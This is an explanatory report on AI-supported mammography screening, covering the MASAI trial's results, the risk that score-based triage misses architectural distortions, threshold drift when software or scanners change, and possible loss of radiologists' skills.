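In the interim results, which covered the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

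| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check that the AI workflow did not lead to many more interval cancers, and it met that test. The rate was 0.88 times that of standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance. ecancer presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval is also consistent with a small increase.

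The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, while the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists might have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening, when they were larger. Others might never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds should help distinguish these possibilities.

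MASAI is still much stronger evidence than a simulation, because radiologists made real decisions under the rule. But it tested triage and AI marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. All the radiologists were moderately or highly experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which often appear as calcifications. Their comparison by cancer type doesn't show whether sensitivity improved equally for masses and distortions.

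### Lesion types that a triage rule handles badly

Score-based triage gives the least attention to cancers that the AI scores too low. How much this matters depends on who reads the low-scoring examinations. Suppose one radiologist finds 75% of cancers and two find 85%, whatever the lesion type. Suppose also the AI gives a high score to 95% of malignant masses but only 60% of malignant distortions. The table shows the share of cancers found.

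| Workflow | Masses | Distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 85% | 85% |
| One radiologist reads low scores, two read high scores | 84.5% | 81% |
| Nobody reads low scores, two radiologists read high scores | 81% | 51% |

The AI's weakness on distortions leads to a loss of 4 percentage points when one radiologist reads every examination, as in MASAI, and 34 points without that radiologist. The real loss would probably be smaller, because cancers with low AI scores tend to be harder for radiologists too. Gommers, the trial's first author, stresses that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram.

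Some researchers have proposed going further, with radiologists reading only the examinations that the AI scores as high risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which this rule could cut radiologists' reading by about 70%, while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The miss rate may be much higher for one lesion type. For example, if distortions made up 10% of the cancers and 40% of the misses, the rule would miss about 11% of distortions.

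Researchers may also choose a triage threshold to save a certain amount of work. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, includes a simulation in which nobody would read examinations with a score of 3 or below. The researchers chose that score in advance because it would remove about half of the examinations. Before using such a rule, a hospital should count the cancers of each type that fall below the threshold.

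A fixed rule can also give different results when the software or the scanner changes. Under MASAI's rule, the Transpara update that Larsen and colleagues studied would reduce the number of screen-detected cancers with only one reader from 95 to 48. It would make no real difference for interval cancers; each version gave about 45% of them the top score. When Google's mammography AI ran live at 12 UK sites, its scores shifted enough that the researchers had to reset the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

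A programme could reduce the risk by letting radiologists override the triage rule. The AI triages mammograms before anyone has looked at them, so the rule can't depend on a radiologist's description of the lesion. A radiologist who is reading alone and sees a possible distortion could still request a second reader, whatever the AI's score. The extra readings would use a little of the time that triage saves, but they would give more attention to distortions, on which the AI is weak.

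### Lost context and practice

Fixed rules can also keep information from clinicians. A score based only on the image doesn't reflect a new lump or a strong family history, so a programme should send women with symptoms to a clinician whatever their score.

Radiologists' practice is harder to protect, because under the Utrecht rule they would read 62% of the examinations and see roughly 59% of the cancers. A radiologist who now sees 30 cancers a year would see about 18, unless she used the time saved to read more of the uncertain examinations. The cancers she no longer saw would tend to be the more obvious ones, so she would still get plenty of practice on difficult lesions but might have less sense of how a typical cancer or normal breast looks.

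A 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, cited by The Decoder, provides evidence that skills decline. Doctors who regularly used AI became worse at finding precancerous growths without it, and their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop. The doctors had also used AI as an assistant during the examination, and separate roles might affect skills differently. A radiologist who reads without seeing the AI's opinion, as in GEMINI, keeps practising the whole task, while one who reads only the cases the AI passes on practises only part of it.
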